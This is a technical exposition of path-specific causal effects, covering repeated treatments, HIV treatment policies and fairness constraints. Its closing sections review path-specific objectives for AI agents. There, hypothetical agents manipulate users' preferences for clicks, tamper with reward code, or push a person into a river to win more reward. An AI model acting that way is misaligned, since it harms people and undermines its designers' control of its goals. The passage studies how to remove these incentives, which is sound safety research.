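A treatment history assigns one treatment value to each period. Here we compare the program in both terms, (a, a), with no program in either, (a\*, a\*). Shpitser counts only proper causal paths, which start at one treatment and don't pass through another. The path A₀ → L₁ → A₁ → Y doesn't count because the history already fixes A₁.

Let ρ be a set of proper paths. Each path in ρ carries the active value of the treatment it starts from, and every other proper path carries the reference value. If Y^ρ is the resulting outcome, the effect of the history along ρ is

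$$E[Y^\rho]-E[Y(a^*,a^*)].$$

For a small example, suppose the first term affects the second only through the mid-year test. There are then six proper paths:

- A₀ → L₁ → Y and A₀ → L₁ → M₁ → Y
- A₀ → M₀ → L₁ → Y and A₀ → M₀ → L₁ → M₁ → Y
- A₁ → Y and A₁ → M₁ → Y

Each variable now has two values, and there are no hidden common causes. The invented percentages below depend on whether a student is in the program in the relevant term.

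| | No program | Program |
|---|---|---|
| **First term:** does extra homework | 40% | 80% |
| Passes the test without extra homework | 30% | 50% |
| Passes the test with extra homework | 55% | 75% |
| **Second term:** does extra homework after failing the test | 20% | 50% |
| Does extra homework after passing the test | 60% | 80% |
| Passes the exam: failed test, no extra homework | 10% | 20% |
| Passes the exam: failed test, extra homework | 30% | 40% |
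| Passes the exam: passed test, no extra homework | 40% | 60% |
| Passes the exam: passed test, extra homework | 80% | 85% |

A path set is edge-consistent if it passes the recanting-witness test for every treatment, meaning that no arrow leaving a treatment begins both a chosen and an unchosen path. Four arrows leave the treatments here, so 2⁴ = 16 of the 64 possible path sets are edge-consistent. The next table shows what goes wrong with the other 48. Its middle columns give the share of students who pass the mid-year test, first as an input to second-term homework and then to the exam.

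| Chosen paths | Input to M₁ | Input to Y | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that start with A₀ → M₀ or A₁ → M₁ | 50% | 50% | yes |
| Both paths from A₁ | 40% | 40% | yes |
| All except A₁ → Y | 70% | 70% | yes |
| All through homework in either term | 70% | 50% | no |
| All through second-term homework | 70% | 40% | no |

In the last two rows, L₁ is a recanting witness because a student may have to count as passing the test when we determine her homework but as failing it when we determine her exam. The second row is simpler than the others because it amounts to offering the program only in the second term. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen show that edge interventions without conflicting assignments reduce to ordinary interventions, which don't need cross-world independence.

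### The edge g-formula

For a consistent set, the edge g-formula gives the mean outcome. Ou, He and Nabi (2026), in *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments*, prove it for any number of treatments, with any number of intermediate variables after each. With C for the baseline covariates, it is

$$E[Y^\rho]=\sum_{c,\,v}P(c)\;E[Y\mid a_Y,\ \text{past}]\;\prod_{V}P(v\mid a_V,\ \text{past}).$$

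The product runs over all the intermediate variables, and "past" means the covariates and earlier intermediate variables. The list a_V now has one value for each earlier treatment. As in the formula for a single treatment, live arrows into V carry the active value and blocked arrows carry the reference value.

Ou and colleagues assume consistency, positivity, edge consistency and the independent-noise model. Their proof works through the variables in time order. Given the earlier variables, the noise in each variable V is independent of everything that produced them, so V has the distribution seen in people with treatment history a_V and the same past. Multiplying these distributions gives the formula.

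Take the first path set in the table, where the program directly changes only homework. The formula becomes

$$\sum_{m_0,l,m_1}P(m_0\mid A_0{=}a)\,P(l\mid A_0{=}a^*,m_0)\,P(m_1\mid A_1{=}a,l)\,E[Y\mid A_1{=}a^*,l,m_1].$$

1. The first factor is the homework rate with the program, 80%.
2. The second uses test results without the program. The share who pass the test is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 55 = 50%.
3. The third gives second-term homework with the program, 50% after failing the test and 80% after passing it.
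4. The fourth uses exam results without the program. Of those who failed the test, 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 20% pass the exam. Of those who passed it, 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 80 = 72% do.

Overall, 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 72 = 46% pass the exam. The same calculation gives 34% with no program and 65% with the program in both terms. The chosen paths therefore account for 12 points of the 31-point increase, and switching the remaining paths afterwards adds the other 19.

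### Grouping, lotteries and components

A school might instead want the effect along every path that runs through homework in either term. That set of paths isn't consistent, and the data only narrow its effect to between 11.6 and 13.2 points. The three usual workarounds give different answers because each replaces the effect the school wanted with a different one.

| Response | Question | Answer in points |
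|---|---|---|
| Group the test with homework | How much runs through homework, the test or both? | 22.4 |
| Draw homework histories at random | What would a lottery of homework histories do? | 14.2 |
| Split the program into components | What would its homework component do alone? | 12.0 |

Grouping combines M₀, L₁ and M₁ into one mediator, so only A₁ → Y counts as direct. The 22.4 points therefore include effects that don't depend on homework.

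When mediators repeat, the lottery draws a whole history at random instead of a single value. Each student receives a pair (M₀, M₁), drawn either from the pairs that occur with the program or from those that occur without it. If the program itself is withheld from everyone, 46.4% of students would pass with pairs drawn from the first group and 32.2% with pairs drawn from the second. This difference of 14.2 points is larger than the natural effect could be. *Does weight mediate the effect of smoking on coronary heart disease?* uses this approach, called the mediational g-formula, with weight as the mediator.

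For the third response, suppose the program consists of lessons and supervised homework sessions, and the sessions directly affect only homework. The 12 points are then the predicted effect of offering the sessions without the lessons.

Treatment components suit survival outcomes, where some patients die before M₁ is due, just as they suit competing events. But the claim about what each component affects has to hold at every one of many visits.

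Vansteelandt, Linder and colleagues (2019), in *Mediation analysis of time‐to‐event endpoints accounting for repeatedly measured mediators*, use path-specific effects to assess how much of a randomized treatment's effect on the time to an event might run through a mediator. The mediator is measured repeatedly at planned visits, but the treatment is assigned only once. They applied the method to LEADER, a trial of cardiovascular outcomes in which some patients died before the mediator was measured. *Methods of analysis for survival outcomes with time-updated mediators* explains that the covariates at each visit include whether the patient is still at risk. The method combines path-specific effects through the successive measurements and allows treatment to affect the confounders.

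### Estimating the effect of a repeated treatment

With a few yes-or-no variables, we can plug observed frequencies into the edge g-formula. With a continuous mediator such as body mass index, we would need to estimate its whole distribution given everything that came before it. Ou and colleagues avoid this by fitting a series of regressions, starting from the outcome and working backwards.

In the school example, the first regression uses the mid-year test and second-term homework to predict exam results without the program. Averaging these predictions over second-term homework with the program gives 20% for students who failed the test and 72% for those who passed. Averaging these two figures over test results without the program gives 35.6% for students who did no extra first-term homework and 48.6% for those who did. Finally, averaging over first-term homework with the program gives 46%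 again.

Errors in these regressions would bias the answer, so the estimator adds a weighted correction for the prediction errors at each step. The weights depend on how likely a mediator value is under one treatment history compared with another. Ou and colleagues use Bayes' rule to calculate this ratio by predicting treatment from the mediator, for instance smoking from body mass index, which is usually easier than modeling the distribution of body mass index among smokers. The estimator remains consistent if, at each step, either the outcome regression or the corresponding treatment regression is correct.

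They tested this estimator, and another that models the mediators' distributions, in simulations with two treatments and four intermediate variables. When all the models were correct, bias was negligible and the 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. When the regressions left out curved terms and interactions, the bias stayed near −0.03 at every sample size. Coverage fell from 96% with 500 people to 88% with 8,000, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. An ensemble of machine-learning methods removed most of the bias, and its coverage rose from about 92% to 94%.

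The application uses data from 2,850 people in the Framingham Heart Study. The treatment is smoking at four examinations, the mediator is body mass index at each of them, and the outcome is systolic blood pressure at the last examination. The table compares smoking throughout with never smoking, in mmHg.

| Effect | Simple regressions (95% interval) | Machine learning (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
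| Total | −4.7 (−16.5 to 7.2) | 0.1 (−0.9 to 1.2) |
| Selected paths through body mass index | −1.8 (−3.2 to −0.5) | −0.7 (−1.2 to −0.1) |
| All other paths | −2.8 (−14.0 to 8.3) | 0.8 (−0.1 to 1.7) |

Both methods suggest that smoking slightly lowered blood pressure along the selected paths, as one would expect if smokers weigh less. The selected paths are only those on which body mass index is the first measured variable to respond to smoking. If smoking changed cholesterol, which then changed weight, the resulting effect on blood pressure would count among the other paths.

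The size of the estimate depends heavily on the choice of regression, which is a reason not to rely on either column. The analysis also excludes people who died or dropped out before the last examination. Because smoking affects who survives, Ou and colleagues warn against reading the results as effects in the original cohort.

They also provide a sensitivity analysis for cross-world independence, in which the analyst specifies how much the mean potential outcome differs between people with and without a given mediator value. The analysis requires discrete variables on the selected paths, so body mass index would have to be divided into categories here.

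### What happens as periods accumulate

Positivity gets harder to satisfy with every period. If half the students are in the program each term, independently of earlier terms, a quarter are in it for two terms in a row, but only 1 in 1,024 are in it for ten. Path-specific effects have a stricter requirement than total effects, because they also require people with one treatment history whose earlier measurements are typical of another. In Framingham, these would be smokers with the cholesterol and blood pressure histories of nonsmokers. Where such people are rare, a few of them get very large weights. Ou and colleagues expect some treatment histories to be sparse in longer studies and suggest pooling information across related regressions.

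Modeling errors can also build up. *Livestock, pathogens, vectors, and their environment*, which estimates how livestock affect the risk of sleeping sickness, describes the usual procedure for the mediational g-formula, in which researchers fit separate regressions for each year and use each year's predictions as inputs for the next. Suppose 90% of a change in L carries over from one period to the next, but the fitted model estimates 95%. After ten periods, the model predicts that about 60% of the change remains, but only about 35% does.

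Simple models can even rule out the correct answer. Shpitser describes this problem, the "null paradox", using a linear regression for the outcome and a logistic regression for a binary L, both without interactions. With these models, the formula for the direct effect can never equal zero, so with a large enough sample an analyst would conclude that there is an effect even if there were none.

The choice of periods is an assumption too, since weight and blood pressure also change between examinations. *Causal mediation analysis for longitudinal and survival data in continuous time* (2025) therefore models exposures, mediators, confounders and the time to an event as continuous functions of age. This avoids a fixed grid of visits, but the model still has to estimate the whole curve from measurements at a few visits.

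With hundreds of time points, even comparing fixed histories becomes impractical. In the HeartSteps trial, a phone app randomized five times a day for 42 days whether to send people a suggestion to be active. These 210 decisions allow more than 10⁶³ treatment histories. Qian (2025), in *Dynamic Causal Mediation Analysis for Intensive Longitudinal Data*, instead changes the treatment at one decision point and keeps the trial's randomization at all the others.

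The effect of this brief departure, or "excursion", splits into a part through the step count in the next 30 minutes and a part through all other routes, including later step counts. The app counts steps right after each suggestion, which leaves little time for a treatment-affected confounder to arise between the suggestion and the count. The comparison also covers only moments when a person could receive a suggestion, which avoids one common failure of positivity. Qian finds that the part through immediate steps became relatively more important as the trial went on. Each of these effects is for a single suggestion, and adding them up need not give the effect of receiving suggestions throughout the trial.

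## How can a decision policy be chosen using path-specific effects?

Clinics usually choose treatments patient by patient. A policy, π, is a rule for doing this, which assigns the treatment π(C) to a person with baseline covariates C. A path-specific effect can be what the policy maximizes, or it can limit how the policy may raise the ordinary outcome:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{path-specific objective:}\quad&\max_\pi\ E[Y(\pi(C),M(a^*))]\\
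\text{path-specific constraint:}\quad&\max_\pi\ E[Y(\pi(C))]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \varepsilon^-\le PSE\le\varepsilon^+
\end{aligned}$$

Research on the objective has mostly concerned medicine, while research on the constraint has mostly concerned fairness.

### Drugs that patients don't take

Some patients take HIV drugs irregularly. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2018) defines policies that maximize a drug's chemical effect, supposing patients took their pills as they would on a reference drug that is easier to take. The numbers below are invented and describe one group of patients.

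| | Reference drug | New drug |
|---|---|---|
| Take it regularly | 80% | 50% |
| Virus suppressed if taken regularly | 70% | 80% |
| Virus suppressed if taken irregularly | 20% | 30% |

The reference drug suppresses the virus in 60% of these patients and the new drug in 55%. If patients took the new drug as regularly as the reference drug, it would suppress the virus in 70%. The direct effect is therefore +10 percentage points, the effect through adherence is −15 points and the total effect is −5 points. A clinic would withhold the new drug if it maximized the total effect but give it if it maximized the direct effect.

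Giving the drug is right only if the clinic can improve adherence. If the clinic closes a share r of the adherence gap between 50% and 80%, the new drug changes suppression by −0.05 + 0.15r. The drug therefore raises suppression only if the clinic closes more than a third of the gap. If the clinic closes less than a third, following the path-specific rule lowers suppression among the patients it was meant to help.

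The rule can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose the new drug's chemical effect is slightly worse for another group (−0.02), but patients in that group find the drug easier to take (+0.06). The path-specific rule withholds the drug from them, although it would help 4 more patients in 100.

### Which policies can be evaluated?

A policy's path-specific value can be unidentified even when the corresponding effect for a fixed treatment is identified. In the earlier fatigue example, the average of Y(a, M(a\*)) is identified, but the path-specific value of a policy that assigns drugs by fatigue score is not, for the same reason that the effect among very tired patients is not identified.

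The general test in *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* adds arrows to A from every variable the policy uses, then checks the districts as before. The test is complete if the policy can be any function of those variables. The effect of a policy that ignores the fatigue score would still be identified.

The objective must also be defined carefully when decisions repeat. The HIV policies can use the six-month CD4 count, a measure of immune function. If the first drug improves this count and the improvement changes later adherence, the objective includes that path. Excluding the path while keeping the count's other effects on the outcome would make the count a recanting witness.

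### The Nigerian HIV study

Nabi, Kanki and Shpitser (2018), in *Estimation of Personalized Effects Associated With Causal Pathways*, learned such policies from the records of more than 50,000 patients in Nigeria with no previous HIV treatment. The study covered five standard first regimens, with decisions at the start and after six months. The outcome was the logarithm of the CD4 count after a year. The main analysis held adherence and drug toxicity at their reference levels.

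They used four methods:

- **G-formula.** Model every variable, then choose the best treatment at the last decision and work backwards.
- **Q-learning.** Also work backwards, but directly model the expected outcome of each choice, with weights that make the mediators look as they would under the reference treatment.
- **Value search.** Estimate the value of every policy in a simple class and take the best.
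- **G-estimation.** Model how the direct effect varies with C, and give the treatment where the effect is positive. For path-specific policies, this works only with a single decision.

The simplest estimator for value search shows how the weights work:

$$E\left[\frac{\mathbf 1\{A=\pi(C)\}\,Y}{P(A=\pi(C)\mid C)}\cdot\frac{P(M\mid a^*,C)}{P(M\mid \pi(C),C)}\right].$$

In the invented group, regular users of the new drug get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and irregular users get 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Their weighted average is 0.5 × 1.6 × 80 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 30 = 70%, as it should be. Nabi and colleagues used a more robust version, which is consistent if any two of the models for treatment, mediator and outcome are correct.

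The table gives the estimated mean log CD4 count under each learned policy. The actual means were 5.64 after a year and 5.54 after six months.

| Method | Outcome measured at | Path-specific policy (95% interval) | Overall policy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-formula | one year | 6.89 (5.76 to 7.10) | 6.79 (5.68 to 6.90) |
| Q-learning | one year | 7.34 (6.10 to 7.55) | 6.89 (5.82 to 7.12) |
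| Value search | six months | 5.58 (5.54 to 5.62) | 5.56 (5.55 to 5.58) |
| G-estimation | six months | 5.62 (5.50 to 5.67) | 5.79 (5.59 to 6.04) |

The conclusion that policies optimizing the direct effect have better outcomes than those optimizing the overall effect rests on comparing two columns that describe different situations. The path-specific column assumes that each patient would have the same adherence and toxicity on any drug as on the reference drug. Unless someone makes that happen, a path-specific policy can't outperform the best overall policy that uses the same information, because the best overall policy is by definition the best under actual conditions.

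The estimates for two decisions are also hard to believe. A mean log of 5.64 corresponds to a typical count of about 280, while 7.34 corresponds to about 1,540, above the paper's normal range of 500 to 1,500. Choosing the treatment with the highest prediction for each patient favors predictions that are too high, and evaluating the policy with the same models repeats the error.

Still, the choice of objective affects the recommendation. In value search, each policy gave one of three regimens to patients below a CD4 threshold and a different one to the rest. The best threshold was 550 for the path-specific objective and 250 for the overall one, so patients with CD4 counts between 250 and 550 would get different drugs under the two objectives.

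### Limits on unfair paths

In fairness research, the path-specific effect is usually that of a sensitive characteristic, S, such as race, and A is the decision. Nabi and Shpitser proposed in 2018 that a prediction is unfair if S influences it along impermissible paths. In *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2018) expect that identifying these paths will require policymakers, legal experts or the public.

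Their example is a child-abuse hotline whose staff decide whether to send a caseworker. A direct effect of race on that decision is clearly impermissible. An effect through behavior that predicts abuse may be acceptable. With M for such behavior, the impermissible effect on the decision is

$$E[A(s,M(s^*))]-E[A(s^*)].$$

A second constraint covers the impermissible effects of race on the outcome, such as whether the child is taken from the family. With K successive decisions, there are typically K + 1 constraints.

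The method begins by looking for a "fair world", p\*, the distribution closest to the observed one, p, that satisfies the constraints:

$$p^*=\arg\min_q D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \varepsilon_j^-\le g_j(q)\le\varepsilon_j^+\ \text{ for every } j.$$

D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ, and g_j is the formula for the jth path-specific effect. In practice the steps are:

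1. Choose the impermissible paths and check that their effects are identified.
2. Fit the statistical models by maximum likelihood while keeping the estimated effects within their limits, usually at zero.
3. Use the constrained models to find the policy with the best expected outcome.
4. Adapt the policy to new cases, which still come from p.

The last step matters because, as *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) explains, new cases, such as job applicants, come from the unfair world. Nabi and Shpitser therefore map new cases to the fair world before making predictions. Nabi and colleagues prove that their policies, suitably adapted, satisfy the constraints for new cases even though the policymaker cannot control some variables. They illustrate the method with synthetic data and real criminal-justice data.

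Invented numbers are the easiest way to show how much a constraint reduces a policy's benefit. Suppose the calls are split evenly between two groups, and the table gives the net benefit of a visit on an agreed scale.

| Risk score | Group s\* | Group s |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −2 | +1 |
| High | +3 | +4 |

The score is high for 30% of calls about group s\* and 50% of calls about group s. Without a constraint, the agency visits all high-risk families and the low-risk families in group s, for an average benefit of 1.70 per call. The direct effect of group membership on visits is 0.70, because staff would visit families from group s\* 70 percentage points more often if they treated them as belonging to group s but left their risk scores unchanged. If that effect must be zero, the best policy visits only high-risk families, and the benefit falls to 1.45. Limiting the effect to 0.10 instead would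 recover about 0.04 of the lost 0.25.

The 0.25 may not be a real loss. If past discrimination affected the records and so distorted the estimated benefits, the unconstrained policy may never have been worth 1.70. Nabi and colleagues call this distortion retrospective bias, and distinguish it from prospective bias, which a new decision rule introduces.

An average effect of zero also doesn't guarantee equal treatment. The agency would satisfy the constraint if it visited every high-risk family in group s\*, but none of the high-risk families and three sevenths of the low-risk families in group s. A separate constraint for each risk level would rule this out.

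For predictions, Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, derive the best constrained solution directly from the unconstrained one. A short calculation for squared error gives the idea. Suppose the unfair effect on a prediction f can be written as E[wf], with weights w like those in the HIV study. If f₀ is the best unconstrained prediction, the best one with no unfair effect is

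$$f=f_0-w\,\frac{E[wf_0]}{E[w^2]},$$

and it adds E[wf₀]²/E[w²] to the mean squared error. With the same weights, removing an unfair effect twice as large therefore costs four times as much accuracy.

### Individualized rules in 2026

*Semi- and non-parametric approaches to individualized treatment regimes* (Dolmatov, Moodie and colleagues, 2026) replaces nested counterfactuals with random draws of the mediators. Its decision rule maximizes the expected outcome minus a cost, which can depend on mediators such as expensive side effects. A path-specific version holds the distribution of one mediator, M₁, at its reference level.

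The path-specific version makes the usual assumption of no unmeasured confounding. It also assumes that the treatment's average effect along the other paths doesn't depend on the value M₁ would have under the reference treatment. They warn that this second assumption is strong and best suited to data in which M₁ is only weakly related to the other mediators. It is doubtful that adherence and toxicity are so weakly related.

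Random draws can also change which treatment looks best. In the AZT example, the drug's total effect on survival was 7 points, but its effect was 3.4 points when antibiotics were drawn at random. If AZT had other drawbacks equivalent to losing 5 points of survival, physicians should still give it, but a rule based on the 3.4-point effect would lead them to withhold it.

Dolmatov and colleagues say their effects remain identified when treatment affects a confounder L, but their printed formula seems to need a correction. The formula doesn't adjust for L, and for the total effect it reduces to an ordinary comparison of treated and untreated people with the same covariates. For AZT, this comparison gives 7 points instead of the 3.4 that follows from their definition. The formula and the definition agree if there is no such L.

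The first of two estimators assumes a particular form for the joint effect of treatment and mediators, and stays consistent if either the rest of the outcome model or the models for treatment and mediators are correct. The second approximates the mediators' distribution with a limited number of points. In simulations with correctly specified models, both produced policies almost as good as the best possible one, and neither was reliably better than the other.

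The application covers 311,474 kidney recipients. The treatment is a kidney from a donor with hepatitis C, the mediator is graft rejection and the outcome is survival time. A negligible part of the effect went through rejection. The rule recommended uninfected donors for most patients, but the 95% interval for the total effect included zero for 31% of patients. Only 3.63% had received a kidney from an infected donor. The researchers conclude that more patients could have received these kidneys without affecting overall survival. The intervals don't establish this, because an interval that includes zero can also include serious harm. The researchers do say that the analysis is meant to illustrate the method, not to guide treatment. Rules learned from two halves of the data gave different recommendations for an estimated 13% of patients.

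### Optimizing an effect that is not identified

When a policy's value is not identified, models that fit the data equally well can imply different rankings of the policies. With AZT and the antibiotics patients would take without it, survival was 65 + 0.4v percent, where v is the unknown percentage of patients who get pneumonia both with and without AZT. Suppose survival with another drug is identified and equals 68%. AZT is better if v is above 7.5 and worse if v is below 7.5, and the data allow any v from 0 to 20.

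One policy can be known to be better than another even when the exact value of each is unknown. If a modified AZT raised survival by 2 percentage points in every patient group and left pneumonia unchanged, its range would be 67% to 75%. This overlaps AZT's range of 65% to 73%, but the modified drug would be better for every value of v. It is therefore better to bound the difference between two policies directly than to compare their separate intervals.

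Sampling error causes another problem, even for identified effects. Suppose ten drugs are equally good, but the estimates for nine have a standard error of 1 point and the estimate for the tenth has a standard error of 10. A policy that picks the drug with the highest estimate will choose the tenth about 44% of the time, and in those cases the estimate will be about 9 points too high on average.

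The weights make this worse for path-specific objectives. With 50% adherence on the new drug and 80% on the reference drug, 1,000 patients on the new drug provide about as much information as 735 unweighted patients. If only 5% took the new drug regularly, the 1,000 would provide about as much information as 78. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the drugs that change adherence most, and the path-specific and total-effect rules are also most likely to disagree about those drugs. This is an inference from the form of the weights, not a finding of the HIV study. Testing the chosen policy on new data would show whether the estimate is inflated.

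The fair-policy method requires identified effects. The published bounds suggest an extension to effects that are not identified, though this too is an inference and not a tested method:

$$\max_\pi\ E[Y(\pi(C))]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{lower bound}(\pi)\ge\varepsilon^-\ \text{ and }\ \text{upper bound}(\pi)\le\varepsilon^+.$$

If the bounds are valid, the chosen policy stays within the limits in every model compatible with the data. The equivalent approach for a path-specific objective is to maximize its lower bound, which favors the drug (68%) over AZT (65%). Someone who wants to minimize the largest possible regret would choose AZT instead, because choosing AZT could lose at most 3 percentage points, while choosing the drug could lose 5.

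Worst-case constraints can reject policies whose true effects are within the limit. AZT's direct effect lies between −13 and −5 points, so it fails a limit of 10 points in either direction even if the true effect is −6. A limit of exactly zero excludes every policy whose bounds have any width. Always giving the reference treatment, a\*, has an effect of zero in every model, so it always passes. The wider the bounds, the more often the optimizer will select a\*, whether or not it is a good treatment.

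## Can an agent's objective count only approved causal paths?

The objective for the HIV policies left out adherence because a clinic might be able to fix it by other means. A designer may also want to leave a path out because an agent could exploit it. Software that recommends articles can get more clicks by learning what its users like or by making their tastes more predictable. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose training such an agent only on the part of its effect that doesn't run through users' preferences.

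The more common remedy is to improve the reward, for instance by subtracting points when preferences change for the worse. That requires someone to specify which preferences are worse, a step Farquhar and colleagues want to make unnecessary.

### Delicate state

This approach splits the state of the world into a robust part, S, which the agent may use to get reward, and a delicate part, Z, which it may not. A delicate state is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. The reward can be hard to specify for several reasons. It may be wrong for a company to rank its users' political views, or the designers may not trust their own ranking. If Z is the code that computes the reward, a penalty for changing it is useless, because the changed code may no longer apply the penalty. And if Z is the price of a share, deliberately moving it may be illegal.

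The proposal also needs a third property, which they call stability, meaning that actions not aimed at Z are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable Z to a puzzle box, which falls apart if someone presses the right spots but survives clumsy handling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people already think for themselves under influences from many directions, but they say stability is hard to prove.

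### When an agent has an incentive to control something

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph in which some nodes represent an agent's decisions and others represent its utility. Here A is a decision and Y is the total reward. The diagram has no function for A until a policy π supplies one, which turns the diagram into an ordinary structural causal model.

There is an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if, under every optimal policy, some alternative action a and some possible observation o satisfy

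$$E_\pi[Y(X(a))\mid o]\neq E_\pi[Y\mid o].$$

On the left, the agent follows its policy, but X takes the value it would have had under a. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) points out that the difference between the two sides is therefore a natural indirect effect through X. If this effect is not zero, the agent's influence on X affects its reward.

A graph allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path leads from A through X to Y. Without such a path, either A doesn't affect X, so X(a) is the value X has anyway, or X doesn't affect Y, so replacing X's value doesn't change Y. To show that such a path is enough, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) constructs a model in which each variable on the path copies the one before it and all other variables are 0. The only optimal action is 1, which gives a utility of 1. Giving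 X the value it would have under action 0 lowers the utility to 0.

Recommended articles affect opinions and opinions affect clicks, so a recommender that maximizes clicks may have an incentive to control opinions. Carey and colleagues suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a model predicts from users' original opinions. The articles still change opinions, but the changed opinions no longer affect the reward.

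### Scoring an action as if Z had not responded to it

Farquhar and colleagues generalize this idea to many time steps. To score an action a, a designer would:

1. Choose a default action, a\*, and assume a policy π for all later actions, normally the one the agent currently expects to follow.
2. Work out the values Z would take from now on under a\*.
3. Work out the rewards under a, with those values in place of the ones that a would produce.
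4. Add up the rewards.

The score is E[Y(a, Z(a\*))]. Subtracting E[Y(a\*)] turns it into a path-specific effect but doesn't change which action is best. With a single decision and Z as the mediator, this effect is the natural direct effect.

The procedure cuts all arrows in the graph from the agent's actions and from S into later values of Z. It cuts the arrows from S because an action could otherwise affect Z by changing S. This leaves no directed path from A to Z, and therefore none from A through Z to Y, so the graphical test rules out a control incentive on Z. Farquhar and colleagues apply the test to the cut graph rather than the original because training makes the agent optimal for the cut graph.

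The cuts exist only in the calculation. In the real world, the agent's actions still affect Z, and the agent can still observe Z and respond to it.

### The ice-cream example

In the first experiment, an agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path, next to a river. The variable Z is the person's position.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
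|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | reward 1, end | reward 1, end |
| Take the short way | nothing happens | reward 10, end |
| Push the person | person falls into the river, reward 0 | nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person, takes the short way and gets 10. A path-specific agent is scored as if the person had stayed on the path, so the short way is worth 0 and pushing doesn't help. It takes the long way and gets 1. The lower reward is intended, because the reward function leaves out the harm to the person. If that harm were counted as a loss of 11 points, the ordinary agent's total would be −1 and the path-specific agent's would be 1.

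As the payoffs stand, however, pushing the person and then taking the long way also scores 1, because there is no penalty for delay. The objective therefore gives the agent no reason to push or not to push, and an agent that did push would then find the person in the river and take the short way. Even a slight penalty for delay, which the melting ice cream suggests, would break the tie.

The path-specific agent also takes the short way if the person falls in by accident, because the score uses the person's current position at each step. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by making the agent act at random 10% of the time. It sometimes pushed the person by mistake and then used the open path, which gave an average of 0.9 with the 11-point penalty. An agent whose score always used the person's original position would have taken the long way even after such an accident.

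A wrong baseline can make the agent useless. Suppose the designer sets Z to "in the river" when the person is actually on the path. The short way then scores 10, although it is blocked. If delay carries a slight penalty, the agent would prefer the short way to pushing the person first. It would still have no incentive to push, but it would keep choosing an action that does nothing and never reach the ice cream.

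### Why the score is not identified beyond one step

If only the next step matters, the score depends on S₁ under a and Z₁ under a\*. This case has no recanting witness, so we can identify the score from experiments unless S₁ and Z₁ have a hidden common cause that puts them in a recanting district.

With a second step, S₁ affects the second reward, R₂, along approved paths, such as S₁ → S₂ → R₂, and along the blocked path S₁ → Z₂ → R₂. S₁ has to take its value under a for the approved paths and its value under a\* for the blocked one, so it is a recanting witness.

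Farquhar and colleagues give S₁ as their example of a problematic variable. Their conclusion about S₁ is correct, but they misstate the criterion. They write that an effect is unidentifiable if and only if there is "no node" of this kind, whereas Avin and colleagues proved that it is unidentifiable if and only if there is one. They also omit the requirement that the path from A to the witness be live.

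In an invented example, a news site can greet new users with a sensational article (a) or an ordinary one (a\*). The next day, 70% of users return after the sensational article and 40% after the ordinary one. Everyone who returns (S₁) acquires a taste for the site's main topic (Z₂), and nobody else does. Returning users click on 10 articles, but would click on only 4 without this taste. Users who don't return click on none.

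The site may build loyalty but may not use changes in taste. In the score for the sensational article, S₁(a) therefore determines who is there to click, while S₁(a\*) determines who has the taste. If v is the share of users who would return after either article, the score per user is

$$10v+4(0.7-v)=2.8+6v.$$

The site can't observe v, because each new user gets only one first article. The two return rates allow any v from 0.1 to 0.4, so the score lies between 3.4 and 5.2. The ordinary article scores 0.4 × 10 = 4 whatever v is, so even unlimited data on users would not show which article the objective favors.

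### Does a simulator solve the problem?

Farquhar and colleagues answer that path-specific effects can be identified under further assumptions, such as counterfactual independence, which designers can make in simulated environments. They add that milder assumptions may sometimes give bounds on them.

A designer can run a simulator with a\*, record Z, then return to the same starting point and run it with a, using the same random numbers and the recorded Z. This is impossible with people. Averaging the results over many sets of random numbers gives the exact score for that simulator.

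But two simulators with the same transition probabilities can give different exact scores. Suppose two programmers each write a simulator of the news site. Both simulators draw a random number u between 0 and 1 for each user, and the user returns after the ordinary article if u is below 0.4. The simulators differ only in how they treat the sensational article.

| | Returns after the sensational article if | Share who return | v | Score of the sensational article |
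|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program | u is below 0.7 | 70% | 0.4 | 5.2 |
| Second program | u is at least 0.3 | 70% | 0.1 | 3.4 |

Both programs match all the data the site could ever collect, but an agent trained in the first would choose the sensational article, while an agent trained in the second would choose the ordinary one, which scores 4. This is an inference from the pair of models in Avin and colleagues' proof, not a published result about simulators.

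For an agent that acts only inside the simulator, as in a computer game, the exact score is the right one. If the simulator represents real users, the way it uses random numbers becomes an untestable assumption about those users. A designer could at least rewrite that part of the simulator in several ways and see whether the agent's choice changes.

The designer could also draw Z at random from its distribution under the baseline instead of reusing each simulated user's own value. On the news site, each user would then have a 40% chance of getting the taste, whether or not that user returns. The sensational article would score 0.7 × (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4) = 4.48 and the ordinary one 0.4 × 6.4 = 2.56.

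This resembles the random draws behind interventional effects. It makes v unnecessary, but it measures a different quantity. The ordinary article scores 2.56 instead of its actual 4, because some draws assign the taste to users who never return. The sensational article now leads by 1.92 clicks, more than the original objective's maximum of 1.2. Farquhar and colleagues don't discuss the connection to interventional effects, so it too is an inference.

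None of this affects the argument about incentives. Any values of Z that don't depend on the agent's action remove the control incentive in the calculation, even if they are badly wrong. Wrong values do, however, change what the agent pursues.

### Which baseline?

Farquhar and colleagues describe three sources for the values of Z. The last column of the table adds the errors that seem most likely with each source.

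| Baseline | Values given to Z | What it needs | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | those that would follow under a default policy | a trustworthy policy and a good simulator of the whole system | treats the default policy's own influence on Z as natural |
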